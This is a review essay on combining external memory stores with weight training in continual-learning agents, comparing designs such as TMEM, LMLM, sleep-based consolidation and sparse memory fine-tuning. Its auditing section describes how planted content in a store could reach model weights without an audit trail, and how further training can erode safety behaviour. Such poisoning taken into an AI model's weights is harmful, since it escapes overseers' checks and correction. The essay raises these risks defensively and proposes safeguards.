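Anthropic's dreaming process uses past sessions to improve an agent's notes, but it doesn't change the weights of the model that reads them. Several research groups propose also training the model on the stored experience. The agent would then keep particular experiences in an external memory, while its weights would change slowly as experience accumulates.

### Why researchers want both

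*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory outside the model. While the agent works, it saves useful observations in long-term memory and retrieves them when needed, so one experience can affect the very next task. Between periods of work, it replays stored experiences to train the core model and compresses or deletes old records.

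The design is meant to combine a store, which records new information quickly and keeps records separate, with weights, which generalise. If the weights are trained rarely, training has fewer chances to damage older knowledge, and the store keeps the agent up to date between training runs. The theory of complementary learning systems describes the same division of work.

Dorovatas and colleagues want training to teach general skills, not to copy every record into the weights. Sun's simulations support this, since copying noisy records in full made predictions worse. But Dorovatas and colleagues present no experiments for their proposal. They also suggest that the agent could compress or discard records once the weights have absorbed them. This is risky because, without those records, no one could check what the training was based on or repeat it after an error.

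Xu, Dai and Zhang give training a smaller role. Their agent normally works from its external memory while a separate process trains new weights in the background. The agent uses the new weights only after they pass checks on what they have learned, what they have retained and how secure they are. Temporary facts, facts about one user and anything that changes quickly stay in the external memory. Training is for behaviour that the agent should show even when it retrieves no record. The timing is difficult because training too early may teach the weights noise, and training too late may teach them outdated information.

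### Facts in the store and skills in the weights

LMLM, a type of language model that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides knowledge this way from the start. Before training, the researchers mark factual statements in the text and insert a database lookup before each value. A sentence about Ada Lovelace's birthplace would then include a query for it and the result, "London". The loss excludes the result, so training doesn't push the weights to produce it from memory. The model learns when to query the database, how to word the query and how to use the result.

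The largest of these models had only 382 million weights, but the models were competitive with much larger ones on standard tests. The researchers also trained ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text, which comes close to comparing the combination with weights alone. The computation was not quite equal, because lookups lengthen the text and another model has to mark the facts beforehand. An operator can correct or remove a fact by changing its database entry.

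LMLM fixes which knowledge goes in the weights and which goes in the database before the agent starts work. The agent can add facts to the database later, but its experience doesn't change its weights. A table of names, attributes and values also has no obvious place for a long episode, such as a failed attempt to repair a program.

### A store that selects what to train on

An external memory could also help decide which experiences are worth training on. In *PANINI*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with whatever recurs often or links many stored experiences. They haven't tested this, since their system keeps the model's weights frozen.

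When Yang, Band and colleagues trained Llama 3 on text generated from books and articles, they used about 700 training tokens for every token of the originals. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it, so storing a record in weights this way takes roughly as much computation as reading it 2,100 times. That might be worthwhile for instructions that an agent needs in every session, but almost certainly not for a note about one customer.

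The choice of which records to train into the weights has to depend on how long each record is likely to stay true, as well as how often the agent uses it. A price list may be the most frequently read record in the store, but if it changes every week, the training soon becomes worthless.

### Training an adapter while the agent works

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, present TMEM, which changes the weights during a task instead of waiting until afterwards. It works as follows:

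1. The agent works normally until its context reaches a limit, set between 4,096 and 12,288 tokens depending on the task.
2. It writes questions and answers about what it has learned, such as why a person in a conversation goes running.
3. The system trains a small LoRA adapter on these pairs for five passes. The adapter has rank 6 and affects only the feed-forward parts of the model's last four layers.
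4. The system clears the context, and the agent continues with the changed weights.

The adapter's initial values matter because training takes so few steps. A LoRA adapter has two matrices, A and B, and A usually starts with random numbers. TMEM instead sets A to the input directions to which the original weight matrix responds most strongly, then trains only B. This raised the score on LongMemEval-S, a test of long-term conversational memory, from 38.5 to 41.2.

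The design allows an agent to write to a text memory and an adapter at the same time, and the paper's abstract describes TMEM as doing both. But in the version Ren and colleagues tested, the adapter replaced the text memory. On the conversation tests, the agent could see its earlier question-and-answer pairs while writing new ones, but had to answer the final question from its weights.

The table compares this version with agents that keep rewriting a summary and with A-Mem, which retrieves linked notes. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

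| Test and model size | Rewritten summary | A-Mem | TMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo conversations, 4 billion weights | 20.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| LoCoMo conversations, 8 billion weights | 24.3 | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| LongMemEval-S, 4 billion weights | 36.5 | 29.2 | 41.2 |
| LongMemEval-S, 8 billion weights | 31.7 | 29.0 | 41.9 |
| Web search for four answers, 4 billion weights | 24.4 | 24.8 | 26.7 |
| Web search for four answers, 8 billion weights | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.4 |

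TMEM matched or beat the text memories in every row, but A-Mem is a weak example of a retrieval system. In tests by Omri and colleagues, A-Mem answered fewer questions correctly than a plain word search and took far longer. TMEM also had an advantage on the conversation tests because its instructions for writing the pairs included the question it would later have to answer, so it could pick out the relevant facts. An agent normally has to write its memory before anyone knows the questions.

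Ren and colleagues measured running time and GPU memory but did not equalise them across methods. With the smaller model, a LongMemEval-S conversation took 6.6 seconds with TMEM, 5.1 with summaries and 15.3 with A-Mem. TMEM used 22.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with about 13 for each of the others. No version of the agent had both an adapter and a store, so the experiment compares the two memories but does not test them together.

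The form of the training text mattered far more than the adapter's starting point. The smaller model scored 41.2 on LongMemEval-S after training on questions and answers, 35.4 after training on summaries and only 10.4 after training on the raw conversation. Ren and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the base model to write question-and-answer pairs that led to better answers later. This raised TMEM's score on the same test by 4.9 points, while similar training raised the two text memories' scores by about 3.3 points each.

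### Moving recent knowledge into slower weights

Other prototypes stop taking in new information from time to time and process what they already have, which their designers compare to sleep. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use a model whose feed-forward blocks change at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to recent text, and slow blocks hold older knowledge. When a fast block is about to change and might lose what it has learned, the system takes these steps:

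1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It makes a second version of the model, the student, which has these new weights and a small set of unused weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only the unused weights, until the student behaves like the model did before the change. The two versions generate the training text themselves.
4. It applies the new weights to the fast block and clears any extra weights that earlier sleep phases had added there.

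The recent knowledge is then stored in weights that change less often. Training doesn't change the slower block's existing weights, which protects the knowledge in them. The supply of unused weights is limited, though, because the suggested implementation includes them in the model from the start and keeps them switched off until needed.

In a further phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice texts about new material. Unlike Anthropic's process of the same name, this dreaming trains the model's weights. The model learns to write useful texts much as it does in SEAL. The table shows how many questions about Wikipedia passages the model answered correctly without seeing the passages.

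| Method | After learning 1 passage | After learning 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain came from the practice texts. Without them, moving knowledge between blocks raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. The full method beat SEAL by 2 to 3 points here. On eight ARC puzzles with five attempts at each, it succeeded 32 times out of 40 (80%) and SEAL succeeded 29 times (72.5%). This difference is too small to establish which is better.

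Only one of the tests, BABILong, included retrieval as a baseline. It hides facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens. The sleep model stayed accurate at that length, while an 8-billion-weight Llama model with retrieval got worse as the text grew. But the researchers had fine-tuned their model for this test, and it did much worse without fine-tuning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of its memory.

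They compared the computation required, but only with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used a quarter of the computation for the same number of steps, but took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same accuracy on three mathematics tests. This is useful evidence about how to train weights, but it doesn't show whether an agent that already has a good external memory would gain from the training.

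### Extra passes before the text disappears

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use a model with both attention and fast weights. When its context window is full, the model runs the same text through its layers several times and updates the fast weights on each pass, using a rule learned in training. It then clears the attention keys and values. It later answers in a single pass, so the extra work doesn't delay the reply.

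To find out why repetition helps, the researchers had the model read four strings of 24 zeros and ones, each removed before the next appeared. The model then had to give the first digit of each string after 32 applications of a fixed rule that updates each digit based on its current value and its neighbours' values. More applications require more calculation, but the amount to remember stays the same. With one pass, the model got all four digits right in about 10% of cases, not far above the 6% expected from guessing. This rose to about 20% with two passes and more than 30% with three or four. The fast weights had enough room for the strings, so the extra passes helped by giving the model time to calculate the answers.

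The same thing happened with arithmetic word problems that were too long for the window. With four passes instead of one, a 1.4-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 61.5% on problems requiring six operations, and from 21.0% to 27.2% on those requiring eight.

Each version trained on the same number of tokens, but training with four passes takes about four times the computation. With the same computation, the single-pass model could have trained about four times as long. None of the versions could retrieve the original text. The problems had at most about 3,300 tokens, which most current models can process in full. The fast weights started from zero for each new problem, so they provided no lasting memory.

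The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that it helps to do some of the reasoning before discarding the text. An agent with an external memory can also do this by working out what follows from a document and writing down the conclusions.

### Training only the memory slots a fact uses

Any system that repeatedly trains its weights on new experience has to limit forgetting. Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits it in a model with a memory layer. When the model learns a new fact, the method changes only the rows of the layer's table that the model uses much more for that fact than for other text.

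To find them, the system counts how often the model reads each row while processing the new text. It compares this with B batches of general text, of which b use the row:

score = (row's share of reads on the new text) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

Suppose there are 999 general batches. A row that receives 2% of the reads but appears in every batch scores 0.02 × log 1 = 0. A row that receives 0.5% of the reads but appears in only nine batches scores 0.005 × log 100 ≈ 0.023. The system trains the second row and leaves the first unchanged, because changing the first could affect almost everything the model does.

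When Lin and colleagues taught models new facts, the models' scores on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods taught the new facts equally well. This is strong evidence that choosing the right weights to update can prevent most forgetting. But the study compared training methods, so it doesn't show whether adding such training to an external memory is a better use of computation than improving the memory itself.

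### Better retrieval as an alternative

The simplest objection to combining the two memories is that a better external memory may be enough. Panini, a system built by Rajesh and colleagues, turns each document into a network of short questions and answers. To find out when Lothair II's mother died, for example, it first searches for who his mother was and then for her date of death. It follows up to five candidate chains at once, so it can still reach the right answer after an early mistake.

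Panini averaged 56.1 on six question-answering tests, compared with 53.3 for HippoRAG 2, the next-best system, and 50.6 for the best plain vector search. Its answering model read an average of 320 tokens per question, while standard retrieval supplied 705. On one set of questions that the stored documents couldn't answer, Panini declined to answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for HippoRAG 2. These gains came from organising and searching the records better, with no change to the model's weights.

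Dorovatas and colleagues reply that long contexts take a lot of computation to process and make models less accurate, and that retrieval is sensitive to wording and can bring in irrelevant text. These are problems for simple systems, but Panini reduces two of them because it processes less text and is less prone to errors caused by irrelevant passages. Their argument is stronger for robots and other agents that take in video or sensor data, where storing and searching every raw experience would require enormous amounts of storage and computation.

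Xu, Dai and Zhang reply that an agent with a frozen model can use what it has learned only when it finds the right record, although their theorem gives no reason to train a frozen model that is already accurate enough. Continual-ARC offers some support for their reply, since training a small model's weights helped it with unfamiliar puzzles, while storing programs did not. But that training relied on a stronger teacher, and the comparison included no system that both trained its weights and kept an external memory.

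### Auditing, reversing and separating weight changes

The other main objection is that lasting weight changes are harder to control. Ding and colleagues point out that updates like TMEM's leave "no audit trail" showing where a change came from, and no way to detect that someone planted its content. Combining the memories also gives planted content a route from the store into the weights. In a simple model by Xu, Dai and Zhang, each interaction with outside content has a probability p of leaving a harmful record. The probability of at least one such record after N interactions is

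1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, the probability reaches 63% after 1,000 interactions. The model assumes that interactions are independent and that no one checks or deletes anything, so it doesn't estimate the risk in a real system. But it shows why training automatically on everything in a store would be unwise.

Further training can also weaken what developers taught the model about following instructions and behaving safely. Rajesh and colleagues say there is not yet a generally reliable way to restore this behaviour without repeating the training that taught it. And each update produces a model that differs from the one people tested before release.

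Xu, Dai and Zhang propose logging which records went into each update, saving earlier versions of the weights and blocking updates that make test results worse. They would also put updates for different users or purposes into separate adapters, which an operator can switch off. Ding and colleagues agree that a bad update is at least contained if it affects only one adapter. They cite PEAM, a system that turns retrieved experience into skills and keeps a separate set of adapters for each category. *Parametric Memory Decoding for Zero-Shot Routing in LoRA-Based External Parametric Memory* (2026) describes several ways to select the right adapter for each query, so separate updates don't have to share one set of weights.

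Giving each user a separate adapter makes deletion easier, but it prevents the weights from learning what many users' experiences have in common, which is the main reason to train them. If 100 users share an adapter and one asks for deletion, the operator has to train it again on the other 99 users' records, so it must keep those records. Merging separate adapters later might recover some of the shared knowledge, but Dorovatas and colleagues say this is still difficult.

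### A test with equal resources

Xu, Dai and Zhang propose an experiment to compare the designs directly. Four agents would use the same base model. One would retrieve past cases, another would retrieve written rules, a third would train its weights, and the last would combine retrieval and training. Each agent would see new concepts only one at a time, then answer questions that combine them. All four would have the same examples and the same limits on computation, tokens, time and storage. If an agent with frozen weights consistently did as well as the agents that train theirs, that would count against training in that field.

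Xu, Dai and Zhang cite an experiment with ParamMem in which training an agent's reflections into its weights worked better than storing them as text, especially on new kinds of questions. They haven't run such an experiment themselves, and they note that this one didn't equalise computation between the two methods. Results for agents with both memories are mixed. Adding training to retrieval helped slightly in the experiment with books and articles but made results worse in Ovadia's tests on recent events.

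The proposed experiment would also test each agent without its stored records. A frozen agent can't improve on this test, because everything it has learned is in the records. The test would show where the knowledge is, but an agent in use normally has its store available. Accuracy with all memories switched on, including cases where the search fails to find the right record, is more relevant to choosing a design.
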